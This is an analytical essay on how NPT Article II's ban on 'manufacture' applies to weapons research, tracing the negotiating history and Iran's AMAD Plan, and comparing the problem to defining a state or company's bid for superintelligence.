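# When does weapons research count as acquisition? NPT Article II, Iran's AMAD Plan and the definition of a bid for superintelligence

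## What does the NPT forbid, and why is the line hard to draw?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises to remain without nuclear weapons. *Iran and the Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Spies, 2007) describes the arrangement as a grand bargain. The states without nuclear weapons give up the option of having them and accept inspection. In return, they keep a right to civil nuclear technology, and the five agree to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

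The promise is hard to apply because building a bomb takes years, and much of the work resembles, or is, work for other purposes. The country breaks its promise at some point along the way, but the treaty doesn't specify when. Iran's AMAD Plan, a group of warhead-related projects that Iran halted in late 2003, is the best documented case of this ambiguity. People who want to forbid attempts to build superintelligent AI have a similar problem, because they also must recognise an attempt before it succeeds.

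### Articles II, III and IV

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, and three of them govern what a state without nuclear weapons may do at home.

Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to "receive the transfer" of nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices", or of control over them; not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them; and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in their manufacture. The ban on transfer covers a ready-made bomb from someone else, and the ban on manufacture covers a bomb the state builds itself. A state can break the ban on assistance earlier, merely by asking for help. But that ban applies only to help with "manufacture", so its scope also depends on what that word means.

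Without the phrase "other nuclear explosive devices", a government could have claimed that its explosive was for peaceful purposes and therefore not a weapon. As Spies recounts, the drafters recognised that there is no basic physical difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a military one, and they banned both. The owner's motives are therefore irrelevant once a device is finished, although they matter a great deal before then.

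Article III requires each state without nuclear weapons to "accept safeguards", meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The safeguards are meant to verify that the state is keeping its promise and to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to explosives. They apply to "source or special fissionable material", broadly uranium and plutonium in their various forms. Inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they find, so they have nothing to count at a workshop that tests explosives but holds no uranium. At a 2005 conference of the NPT's parties, a US diplomat, whom Spies quotes, described the extreme case, in which a state might build a mockup of the complete non-nuclear shell of a bomb while still meeting its safeguards obligations on all its nuclear material.

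Article IV protects civil nuclear work. It recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" if they act "in conformity with Articles I and II". (Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from passing on weapons or helping others to make them.) The parties also undertake to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information. The scope of the right has long been disputed. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton summarises the dispute as two questions: whether the right covers plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium or only power reactors, and whether a state forfeits it by breaking its safeguards obligations, which Article IV does not mention.

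Civil nuclear work is lawful if it conforms to Article II, which forbids manufacture, but none of the three articles defines "manufacture". The treaty defines only one term, "nuclear-weapon State", in Article IX. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* that the treaty does not even define a nuclear weapon, or specify what evidence would show that a state is seeking one. The negotiators argued about the word "manufacture", and in 1968 the US arms control director, William Foster, gave senators a test based on an activity's purpose, but the treaty includes no such test.

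### The path to a warhead

Making a usable nuclear weapon involves three broad stages. A state first needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It then has to turn that material into a working warhead, a stage specialists call weaponization. Finally, it has to fit the warhead to a missile or a bomb. Many of these steps are dual-use, meaning the same work has both forbidden and permitted applications. The sequence below follows the order of steps in the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

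| Step | What it achieves | Permitted uses of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, milling and conversion | Turns uranium ore into a form that an enrichment plant can process | Reactor fuel |
| Enrichment | Raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction | Fuel for power and research reactors; naval propulsion |
| Plutonium production and reprocessing | Creates plutonium in a reactor, then separates it from the spent fuel | Electricity, research and plutonium-based reactor fuel |
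| Metal fabrication | Turns the material into metal parts | A few reactor types; some conventional military uses of uranium metal |
| Warhead design and assembly | Surrounds the fissile core with the parts that make it explode | For some of the research and components, industry and conventional arms; for a complete design, none |
| Nuclear explosive testing | Proves that the device works | None, since Article II bans explosive devices for any purpose |
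| Integration with a delivery system | Fits the warhead to a missile or bomb | For the missile, conventional warheads; for the nuclear fitting, none |

At the fissile-material stage, the overlap is close to complete. Acton (2009) writes in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that "almost all nuclear technology in use around the world today is 'dual use'". Enrichment is the plainest example, because the gas centrifuges that make low-enriched fuel for power stations can also make highly enriched uranium for weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026).

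The Arms Control Association considers producing fissile material arguably the hardest and most expensive part of a nuclear weapons effort. It is also the part with the best civilian explanation, which makes the line hard to draw. Iran shows how far a state can take this part of the work. In May 2025, shortly before US and Israeli air strikes on its nuclear sites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service reports both this judgment and US officials' earlier estimates that the remaining work on the weapon would take from several months to about a year.

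Weaponization research has fewer legitimate uses outside a nuclear weapons program, but it has some. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) lists several kinds of research that could contribute to a warhead without involving nuclear material, including work on high-precision explosives and neutron sources. Neutron sources also have ordinary industrial uses. Dalton and colleagues note that uranium metal has little practical use in common commercial reactors but has legal conventional military uses, so a stock of it is weak evidence of a nuclear weapons program unless other evidence supports that conclusion. Missiles are even more ambiguous, because Article II does not mention them and most of the world's missiles carry conventional warheads.

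The stages also do not have to come in order. When US intelligence agencies estimated how long Iran would need for a bomb, they assumed that it could enrich uranium and work on the warhead at the same time. A state might also produce its fissile material late or obtain it abroad, which is why Dalton and colleagues argue that warhead work should cause concern even when there is no visible sign of fissile material production. Warhead work can therefore begin long before there is any undeclared uranium for inspectors to find.

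### Drawing the line late or early

According to Spies, the parties to the NPT do not accept that "manufacture" means only completing a bomb. That reading would give a clear rule, leave scientific research alone and spare everyone from guessing at a government's motives. But it would also permit almost everything short of a finished bomb. As Spies points out, a state could build all the parts of a nuclear explosive, store them separately and still comply with the treaty. Other governments would learn of a breach only when they already faced a nuclear-armed state, too late for the treaty to prevent it.

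If the line is drawn earlier, a state breaks Article II once it does work that brings a bomb closer. That rule covers the shelf of parts, but it also covers the enrichment plant, and civil enrichment under safeguards has at least a strong claim to protection under Article IV. The rule therefore needs a way to tell a civil plant from one meant for weapons. The US diplomat at the 2005 conference listed warning signs: enrichment or reprocessing with no clear economic or peaceful justification, secret facilities and purchases, safeguards violations that the state fails to help put right, and deception. Spies replies that a state could do these things without necessarily trying to acquire a weapon. It might want the prestige of mastering an advanced technology, or fuel for naval reactors, and governments fund many programmes that an outside critic would call uneconomic.

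His reply is stronger against the economic test than against secrecy and deception, which are harder to explain by prestige. But secrecy can also have a lawful motive. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that when the IAEA was investigating suspected warhead work, Iran objected that resolving some of the questions would reveal sensitive information about its conventional forces and missiles. A government might make that objection even if it had no weapons programme to hide.

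An early line therefore tends to depend on purpose, which is difficult to prove. Acton argues that the IAEA's investigators do not and cannot assess a state's intentions. In his view, when governments make intent the issue, they end up in unresolvable arguments over ambiguous activities and become less likely to act decisively. In Arms Control Wonk's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), he says he would rather look at what a non-compliant state has done than at why it did it.

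Acton's advice is good where the rules specify acts. One can determine whether a state declared a consignment of uranium without knowing its intentions. But the advice assumes that the state has already broken a rule, and under Article II the dispute is over whether it has. The article doesn't list forbidden steps short of a weapon, and building an enrichment plant is the same act whether its purpose is civilian or for weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts remain divided over whether a state's apparent intentions can establish a violation of Article II at all.

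Dalton and colleagues tried to find a middle position between the two lines. They spent six years consulting dozens of experts and officials, and produced a scheme that sorts activities into green for peaceful, yellow for dual-use and red for work whose only application is in weapons. They found that technical facts alone rarely settle what a country's programme is for, so the scheme also takes into account whether the scale and timing of an activity suit its stated purpose, whether separate activities fit together as parts of a weapons effort, and whether the programme has the features that civil programmes normally have. The absence of those features counts as evidence. For example, a country that says it enriches uranium for power stations but has no plant to turn it into fuel should attract questions.

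This is more disciplined than guessing what leaders want, but it still means inferring purpose from circumstances, and it will sometimes be wrong about an innocent country. Such false alarms are acceptable under the scheme because it is meant to start a conversation early, while diplomacy has time to work. A finding that a state has broken a treaty would need stronger evidence, because it could lead to sanctions or worse.

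### Superintelligence and the idea of a bid

The closest thing in AI to a sensitive nuclear activity is the training run, the computation that produces or further adjusts an AI model. The largest runs use great numbers of specialised chips. Superintelligence means, roughly, an AI system that surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. A bid for superintelligence is an attempt by a state or company, not yet successful, to build such a system or to gain a decisive advantage through it. Writers disagree about what counts as a bid. A norm against bids would be a shared expectation that such attempts are illegitimate, whether or not a treaty backs it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work toward superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would put the norm into law, at first between the United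 States and China. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft's opening prohibition is modelled on Article I of the NPT.

AI poses almost the same dilemma as nuclear weapons. MIRI holds that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely bring catastrophe, and anyone who shares even part of that fear will see little use in a rule that applies only once the system exists. But large training runs also produce the models that companies sell for writing software or answering questions, on the same chips and with much of the same research. An outsider who detects a large run cannot tell from the hardware whether its owner wants a better product, a superintelligence, or both. The difference could matter a great deal because the draft would let signatories respond to "credible evidence" of an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. The AI case is harder in one respect, because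 governments can recognise a completed nuclear bomb without a treaty definition, but there is no agreed test for a completed superintelligence. Even a rule that applied only to completed systems would therefore need a definition.

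## What did the negotiators mean by "manufacture"?

The United States and the Soviet Union each brought a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva conference that they co-chaired. Under both drafts, states without nuclear weapons would have promised not to manufacture them. Under the Soviet draft of 24 September 1965, those states would also have promised not to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. The final treaty contains no such promise, and part of the argument over Article II is about what the omission means.

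### The Soviet clause on preparation

The standard account of the negotiation is Shaker (2016), the online edition of a history that Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who attended the talks, first published in 1980. Shaker suspects that the Soviet drafters had West Germany in mind. When it joined NATO, West Germany had pledged not to manufacture atomic weapons on its territory, which left open the possibility of making them elsewhere. The Soviet draft closed that gap by barring both manufacture and preparation, whether a state acted alone or with others, at home or abroad.

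Sweden questioned whether the clause was workable. On 24 February 1966 its delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked at which rung it would be "reasonable and feasible" to stop a state. She agreed that it was important to stop states as early as possible. But she said that banning the first steps would mean probing "the preliminary thinking of politicians and the laboratory research of scientists", which she thought difficult and intrusive, while a ban on only the final act would come late in a long chain of decisions. She asked whether the negotiators could find a "middle link" and focus the prohibition there.

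Roland Timerbaev, who was on the Soviet negotiating team, gives more of Myrdal's speech in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). In his account, her first stage included planning weapons research and perhaps even building a plant to produce fissile material, because a government could do all of this and make the political decision about a bomb later. The decisions that committed a government, such as organising tests, came afterwards and would leave clear evidence. Sweden had its own reasons to be careful on this question, since it had done research on atomic weapons until the early 1960s.

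In March 1966 the United States amended its own draft, and Shaker and Timerbaev describe the change differently. According to Shaker, the amendments mentioned preparation only in the ban on assistance. According to Timerbaev, they banned states without nuclear weapons from preparing to make them, with or without outside help. Shaker's version is probably right, because it is more specific and he returns to the point when he discusses assistance. If so, neither the original draft nor the amended one would have forbidden a state from preparing to make a bomb on its own.

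The committee doesn't seem to have discussed the clause on preparation at length. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Meeting* (1966) covers a debate on 28 April, two months after Myrdal's speech. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, spent most of his time attacking the American draft, which he said would let West Germany get access to nuclear weapons through NATO. When he summarised the commitments in the Soviet draft, he described bans on transferring weapons and on sharing their ownership, control or use, but didn't mention preparation. Czechoslovakia's delegate, who was defending the same draft, said that states without nuclear weapons would renounce their "manufacture", and he didn't mention preparation either. This is the record of only one meeting, and delegates may have discussed the clause at others that year.

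In August the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1966) reported to the UN General Assembly that its session had produced no specific agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled Articles I and II in private talks in New York from late September to December 1966. By early December they had a text, which Timerbaev says went into the final treaty unchanged. The text banned manufacture, acquisition and assistance in manufacture, but had no clause on preparation.

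Timerbaev follows the New York argument over transfers to NATO version by version, but he does not explain why preparation was left out. He reports only that the two sides decided not to define the terms. He says Moscow mainly wanted the treaty to prevent a shared NATO nuclear force and to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. A delegation with those aims may well have given up "prepare" easily once it had a strong ban on transfers.

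Other governments then wanted to know what they would be giving up. In November 1967 Switzerland sent the two co-chairmen a note interpreting the ban as not covering mining or enriching uranium, extracting plutonium from nuclear fuel, or making fuel elements or heavy water, "when these processes are carried out for civil purposes". Timerbaev reports that neither superpower disagreed. Japan made a similar point in May 1968 about several kinds of advanced reactor research, including fusion. Both governments were protecting civil industry and did not ask about detonators, explosives tests or a bomb design on paper, so their exchanges with the superpowers left the status of Myrdal's middle rungs unchanged.

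### What Foster told the Senate

Foster, who led both the US arms control agency and the American delegation in Geneva, came closest to answering her question. He did so in July 1968, after the treaty had opened for signature, in a statement for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on it. The statement appears in the published hearings as an "extension of remarks" in reply to questions about nuclear explosive devices, and Shaker reproduces it.

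Shaker reports that the United States believed nobody could yet formulate a comprehensive definition or interpretation of "manufacture" under Article II. It instead offered some general observations, the first of which begins "For example".

That first observation is the purpose test. Foster told the senators that facts indicating a state was doing something in order to acquire a nuclear explosive would "tend to show non-compliance". The test applies to any activity, with or without nuclear material. It also refers to acquiring, the broader of the two verbs in Article II. But "tend to show" means that proof of such a purpose would be evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that a state had broken the treaty. Foster did not say that a weapons purpose is a breach in itself.

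He then gave, in brackets, two examples of what would count as "manufacture": building an experimental prototype of a nuclear explosive, and producing components that "would only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device". Under the first example, a government could not exempt its first bomb by calling it an experiment. The second matters more, because a state that made such components would break its promise even before assembling them. However, the word "only" limits this example considerably, because it excludes every dual-use part.

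The bracketed passage begins with "Thus", so Foster seems to have offered the examples as applications of the purpose test. A prototype bomb is an easy case because its purpose needs no separate proof. If that reading is right, producing a dual-use part could also count as manufacture when other evidence shows that its owner wanted it for a bomb. But the two examples are the only things Foster expressly placed under the word "manufacture", and a cautious lawyer could treat them as the limit of what the word covers. Most of the later disagreement about his testimony is between these two readings.

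Foster also said that placing an activity under safeguards would not "in and of itself" settle whether it complied with the treaty, although it would help to allay suspicion. A plant could therefore pass every inspection and still be part of a violation if its owner was running it to get a bomb.

His second paragraph lists activities that the United States would not consider violations "per se". They include uranium enrichment and stockpiling fissionable material in connection with a peaceful programme, provided both are under Article III safeguards. He also said that states could, under safeguards, develop plutonium-fuelled power reactors, including by research on the properties of plutonium metal, and develop and use fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume.

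James Acton writes on Arms Control Wonk that most people quote only the sentence about purpose, and that he had never seen this paragraph until someone gave him a copy of Shaker's history. The reference to plutonium metal is surprising because the plutonium in a bomb's core is also metal. Foster evidently did not think that work became unlawful just because it was technically close to a weapon. Acton concludes that Foster would have allowed almost anything short of building a weapon, provided that the state accepted safeguards and had peaceful intentions.

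The qualifier "per se" means that enrichment alone is not proof of manufacture, though enrichment combined with other evidence could be. The list of permitted activities covers only reactors and nuclear material. Foster did not say whether a state could test conventional explosives for a warhead or model a nuclear explosion on a computer, an omission that matters for Iran.

### Three readings of the word

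This history allows three readings of "manufacture". Under the finished-device reading, a state manufactures a nuclear explosive only when it completes one. The component reading also covers prototypes and parts usable only in a nuclear explosive. Under the purpose reading, any activity can breach Article II if its purpose is to acquire a nuclear explosive. The table applies each reading to the same activities.

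| Activity | Finished-device reading | Component reading | Purpose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a nuclear explosive | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Making all the parts and storing them unassembled | No breach | Breach, if any part has no other use | Breach, if the purpose is a bomb |
| Making one part that only a nuclear explosive needs | No breach | Breach | Breach in nearly every case, since the part reveals its purpose |
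| Testing dual-use detonators for a warhead | No breach | No breach | Possible breach |
| Designing a warhead on paper or by computer | No breach | No breach, since nobody has made a part | Possible breach |
| Enriching uranium under safeguards for power stations | No breach | No breach | No breach |

It is hard to find a negotiator who held the finished-device reading. Spies, who doesn't defend the reading himself, writes that some of the negotiating parties originally took "manufacture" to suggest a completed device. But his evidence, cited through Shaker's history, is the Swiss note, in which Switzerland asked about civil mining, enrichment and fuel. A government can believe that civil enrichment is not manufacture without believing that bomb parts are lawful.

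The component reading comes from Foster's two examples. One can apply it by looking at an object and asking what else it could be used for, without having to establish what a government was thinking. Anyone who shares Acton's doubts about judging intentions therefore has a reason to prefer it, although Acton himself says the negotiators agreed on a set of "purpose criteria".

Timerbaev comes close to the purpose reading. He sees two important points in Foster's statement, the purpose of a nuclear activity and the effectiveness of the IAEA. The United States also relied on purpose when it found in 2005 that Iran had violated Article II.

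Governments have not always had to choose. Spies describes a prevailing view that a real weapons effort would necessarily break some provision of Article III along the way, because a bomb needs fissile material and safeguards cover it. This shortcut is sensible for a secret enrichment plant but doesn't work for detonator tests, which need no uranium.

### Testing the readings against the rules of interpretation

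Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, contain the usual rules for interpreting a treaty's terms. The convention does not apply directly to earlier treaties such as the NPT, but lawyers generally accept that these two articles express customary law, which binds states anyway.

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties, and of later practice that establishes their agreement on what the treaty means. A word can have a special meaning if the parties intended one. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use supplementary material, including the drafting history, to confirm a meaning already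 reached, or to find one when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The Soviet "prepare" clause and the Geneva speeches are part of the drafting history, so an interpreter considers them after the words of the treaty itself.

The wording of Article II gives the finished-device reading some support. It forbids states to manufacture "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and a detonator is neither. The ban on receiving weapons uses the same phrase, and Spies takes that ban to refer to a completed device. Reading the phrase the same way in both bans would be consistent, but manufacturing a weapon, unlike receiving one, takes months or years. In ordinary speech, a state could be manufacturing a weapon before it has finished one, just as a factory is manufacturing cars on a day when no finished car leaves the building.

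The ban on assistance also suggests that "manufacture" covers more than completing a weapon. A state may not seek or receive help "in the manufacture" of a nuclear explosive, and such help is usually with some part of the process. If manufacture meant only completion, a state would break the treaty by asking a foreign company to make a bomb component, but not by making the component itself. According to Shaker, the American amendments of March 1966 did treat preparation this way, banning help with it but not the preparation itself. But the Americans had to add the word "preparation" to do so. The final treaty uses the single word "manufacture" in both bans, so it presumably means the same thing in each.

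The purpose reading, by contrast, is too broad. In ordinary English, a physicist who models a warhead on a computer is not manufacturing anything, though her work may be dangerous. The negotiators also used words for earlier stages of the work elsewhere in the treaty. Article IV refers to "research, production and use" of nuclear energy, and the preamble mentions the "development" of nuclear explosive devices. Article II uses neither "research" nor "development". It also does not forbid a state to try to make a bomb alone. The drafters used "seek" to cover attempts, but only attempts to get outside assistance.

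Supporters of the purpose reading can draw on the rest of Article 31 in reply. The NPT exists to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and a rule that ignored years of warhead research would serve that aim badly. Article IV protects nuclear energy only for "peaceful purposes", so the treaty already uses purpose to separate protected work from unprotected work. Switzerland made the same distinction in its note, which it wrote to protect its own industry but limited to civil purposes.

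There is also a precedent for reading an unwritten duty into Article II. Timerbaev explains that the article does not forbid states without nuclear weapons to help other countries make them. Several governments, including the Scandinavian ones, tried to correct this at a conference of the parties in 1980, but most delegations did not want to reopen the text. By Timerbaev's account, a wide consensus nevertheless developed that these states had a "silent" obligation not to give such help, because otherwise the treaty would defeat its own purpose. One could similarly argue that a state has a silent obligation not to work on a warhead, though there is no comparable consensus that warhead research breaks Article II.

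Later practice gives the purpose reading a little support. Timerbaev cites the statements West Germany, Japan and Australia made about their understanding of the treaty when they ratified it, and takes them as evidence that a programme's goals matter. He also cites the export guidelines that fifteen supplier countries agreed in London in 1977. Suppliers were to transfer sensitive items only if the receiving government gave a formal assurance ruling out any use leading to a nuclear explosive. This shows that many important governments cared what nuclear technology was for. It doesn't show that all the parties agreed on the meaning of "manufacture", which Article 31 requires. A supplier may also demand an assurance because it isn't sure that the treaty is enough.

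The component reading therefore fits the treaty's text best. It treats manufacture as a process but still requires that somebody is making something. Purpose can still matter, since whether a machined part belongs to a bomb may depend on why someone made it. Considering purpose would extend the component reading to some dual-use parts, and it fits Foster's phrase "tend to show". It would not extend the ban to calculations and designs that never became hardware. To argue that the ban covers those, a lawyer has to rely more on the treaty's object and purpose than on its words.

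### Does dropping "prepare" make preparation lawful?

The simplest argument from the drafting history is that the Soviet Union proposed a ban on preparation, the final treaty has none, and preparation is therefore permitted. Interpreters give weight to rejected proposals, and the negotiators plainly knew that preparation and manufacture were different, because they had both words in front of them. Spies, who has little sympathy for a broad reading, thinks the Soviet wording would have given more assurance against states that sought a weapons capability by legal means, even though "preparation" would have been just as hard to interpret and verify. This is a reason to think that dropping the Soviet wording made a difference.

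Shaker also draws a conclusion from the missing words, but a limited one. Since the final text does not ban assistance in preparations for manufacture, he thinks it "possible to conclude" that states without nuclear weapons may seek or receive help from nuclear-weapon states with activities that do not "constitute or involve" manufacture. This is almost true by definition, and the missing clause does not help us decide which activities constitute manufacture.

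Neither Shaker nor Timerbaev documents why the negotiators dropped the clause. They may have wanted preparation to remain lawful. But they may also have agreed with Myrdal that nobody could police it, thought that "manufacture" already covered the steps that worried them, or stopped caring once they had settled the clauses on NATO. Both sources record Myrdal's objection that a ban on the earliest steps would be hard to apply and would intrude on politicians and scientists, but she did not argue that preparing to build a bomb was innocent.

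Foster's testimony also counts against the simple argument. The preparation clause had disappeared by December 1966. A year and a half later, Foster, who had led the American side of those talks, told the Senate that making certain components, which many people would call preparation, was manufacture. He cannot have thought that dropping the clause had legalised everything up to final assembly. The omission is decent evidence that *some* early steps are lawful, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that all of them are.

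Arguments from rejected proposals can also work against a would-be bomb-maker. In October 1967 and again in February 1968, Brazil proposed that Article IV give every party the right to research, produce and use nuclear explosive devices for civil purposes. The other negotiators did not accept the change. If rejected proposals are good evidence, this one suggests that Article IV does not protect research on nuclear explosives. But an activity can be unprotected without being forbidden, so the rejection doesn't settle the meaning of Article II either.

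### How far does Foster's testimony bind other states?

An American official's testimony to the Senate does not generally create obligations for other countries. The United States had said as much during the negotiation. In April 1967 it gave the Soviet Union interpretations it had prepared for its NATO allies, on matters such as the stationing of American weapons in Europe. On 27 May Roshchin told Foster that a unilateral interpretation would not bind Moscow. The American delegation replied on 2 June that under international law no government could impose its interpretation of the treaty on the others. The exchange, which Timerbaev recounts, was about NATO, but the principle applies equally to what Foster told the Senate about manufacture a year later.

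There is some evidence that other governments accepted the testimony, which would give it more weight. On Arms Control Wonk, Acton cites the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat for the claim that nobody has challenged the Foster criteria. Timerbaev makes the same claim and adds that the criteria summarised understandings reached in private talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between the United States and its allies. If so, Foster was reporting a shared view. Timerbaev's account is valuable because he negotiated for the Soviet side, but he was writing three decades later and quotes no record of those talks.

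The absence of a challenge is weaker evidence than it sounds. Silence usually counts as agreement only when a government had some reason to speak, and a foreign ministry has no general duty to answer what officials tell the US Senate. Silence is stronger evidence for Foster's definition of a nuclear weapon. On 8 June 1967 he told the Geneva committee that all nuclear weapons release a huge amount of energy in a short time from a small, light source, and nobody objected. Timerbaev reasonably treats the definition as part of the treaty's history, because Foster gave it to the other negotiators while they could still change the text. He gave the manufacture criteria to senators after the treaty had opened for signature. Silence is also stronger evidence for the NATO interpretations, because Washington had shown them to Moscow in advance and warned that it would be unable to ratify the treaty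 if the Soviet Union objected.

Acton finds the testimony illuminating but concedes that one more paragraph of it "hardly settles" the law. It is best seen as good evidence of what one of the treaty's two main authors meant and fair evidence of what the other was willing to accept. It limits the United States most, because an American official who claimed that safeguarded enrichment for a peaceful programme by itself breached Article II would contradict what the Senate heard when deciding whether to approve the treaty.

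## What did Iran do under the AMAD Plan?

The IAEA believes that in the early 2000s, mostly under the AMAD Plan, Iran tested conventional explosives for a warhead and modelled a nuclear device on a computer. Iran denies this and says it has always rejected nuclear weapons. Foster's testimony left open whether the NPT prohibits either activity.

The public record comes mainly from IAEA assessments of 2011 and 2015, an archive that Israel seized in 2018, and an IAEA report of May 2025 on undeclared sites. The later evidence makes the work look more advanced and its purpose clearer, but much of it came through Israel, which is hostile to Iran.

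### From the Physics Research Centre to the halt order

The IAEA (2011) traced the work to the late 1980s, when Iran began buying nuclear equipment covertly. In 1989 Iran set up the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran confirms the centre existed, but says it prepared the country for nuclear attacks and accidents, advised the Ministry of Defence, and stopped this work in 1998. Several governments told the IAEA that the centre had managed an undeclared nuclear programme.

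According to those governments, Iran had consolidated the centre's activities in the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s, with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as its executive officer. Most of the work seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003. Project 5 was meant to supply uranium for a secret enrichment programme, and Project 111 was a study of how to fit a new payload into the Shahab 3 ballistic missile. In 2008 the IAEA could not show Iran any connection between the two projects, but it later saw documents connecting them, which linked nuclear material to the new payload.

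Senior Iranian officials ordered a halt to the AMAD Plan in late 2003. The governments that reported the order to the IAEA attributed it to growing concern about security in and around Iraq, which US-led forces had invaded that spring. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) adds that Iran may also have been responding to an Iranian opposition group's exposure of two secret nuclear sites in 2002. Staff stayed on to record what their projects had achieved, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. Iran also cleared the whole Lavisan-Shian site and says it did so to return the land to the municipality.

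Some of the work resumed later. Fakhrizadeh remained in charge, first in a new section under the Ministry of Defence, then at a university in Tehran, and from 2011 at the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research. The IAEA eventually concluded that some activities had continued after 2003 but were not part of a coordinated effort, and it found no credible sign of any after 2009. Iran Watch, however, describes the later work as smaller but still coordinated. The IAEA had said in 2011 that it knew less about this period than about the years before the halt, so its conclusion about the later work is less secure.

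### Where the evidence came from

Much of the case in 2011 depended on what the IAEA calls the "alleged studies documentation", a collection of more than a thousand pages that one unnamed government supplied. The collection, which the IAEA learned of in 2005, contains letters, reports, engineering drawings and videos about a uranium project, high explosives and the redesign of the missile's payload chamber. More than ten governments contributed other information, such as financial records and details of purchases and travel. The IAEA also bought satellite images, searched scientific publications and interviewed people who had been involved, including a member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran enrich uranium.

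Iran sent a 117-page reply in May 2008. It confirmed some of the names, places and organisations in the collection, but dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. Iran argued that someone could have manipulated the files because they were electronic. The IAEA thought the volume and complexity of the material made forgery unlikely. It also found that its various sources agreed on technical content, people and dates, and judged the information "overall, credible".

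That agreement is good evidence against a crude forgery. It would be weaker evidence if some of the governments had been passing on each other's intelligence, which nobody outside the IAEA can check because the agency didn't name them. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, the IAEA presented its analysis of the missile payload, and Iran conceded that if the underlying information were true, it would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. The two sides' disagreement about the payload is therefore over whether the documents are authentic.

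### The twelve areas of concern

In July 2015, on the day Iran and six powers announced their nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a "road-map" for resolving the remaining questions by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August. The IAEA replied with questions in September, and its experts then held meetings and visited sites in Iran. The IAEA reported the results in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), which revisited each of the twelve areas in the 2011 annex.

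| Area | Claim in 2011 | Iran's explanation | IAEA's verdict in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | A military structure ran the work, first through the Physics Research Centre and then through the AMAD Plan | No coordinated weapons programme existed, and the AMAD Plan was not part of one; Iran confirmed much of the information about its organisations | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure "suitable for" coordinating relevant work |
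| Procurement | People linked to AMAD bought or sought useful equipment, such as high-speed switches and cameras | Iran asked about one camera, for a conventional purpose, and never bought it; a named company had not sought switches | No new information; no known attempts after 2007 |
| Nuclear material | Iran was seeking a secret source of uranium for a warhead | Iran had declared the suspected mine in 2004 | No sign of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared; any uranium available to AMAD was too little to distinguish from measurement error |
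| Nuclear components | Iran had a document on shaping uranium metal, may have obtained a bomb design, and did preparatory work on metal parts | Iran did no metalwork specifically for nuclear devices and would not discuss similar work for other purposes | No activity directly traceable to the document or to a design from the smuggling network |
| Detonators | Iran developed fast detonators suited to a bomb | They were for safer handling of conventional explosives, and later for the oil and gas industry | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, but with growing other uses |
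| Multipoint initiation | Iran tested a hemispherical system for setting off explosives | The work was for conventional munitions, and none of it was hemispherical | Relevant to a nuclear explosive and to a few other applications |
| Hydrodynamic experiments | Iran installed a chamber at Parchin for testing how a bomb's core compresses | The building had always stored chemicals for making explosives | The evidence does not support Iran's account; Iran's alterations seriously undermined verification |
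| Computer modelling | Iran modelled the core of a nuclear device | It never did so; other modelling was for conventional arms | Iran did model a nuclear device, but the calculations were incomplete and fragmented |
| Neutron initiator | Iran worked on a small neutron source to start the chain reaction | It did only general neutron research | No firm conclusion; one piece of evidence was weaker than the IAEA had thought |
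| Nuclear test | Iran may have prepared for an underground test | None recorded in the assessment | No new information |
| Fitting a missile | Engineers studied how to put a new payload in the Shahab 3 | The documents were easy to fabricate | Two workshops exist and match the documents; otherwise nothing new |
| Fuzing and firing | Iran worked on a system to explode the payload in the air or on impact | The material was "an animation game" | No new information |

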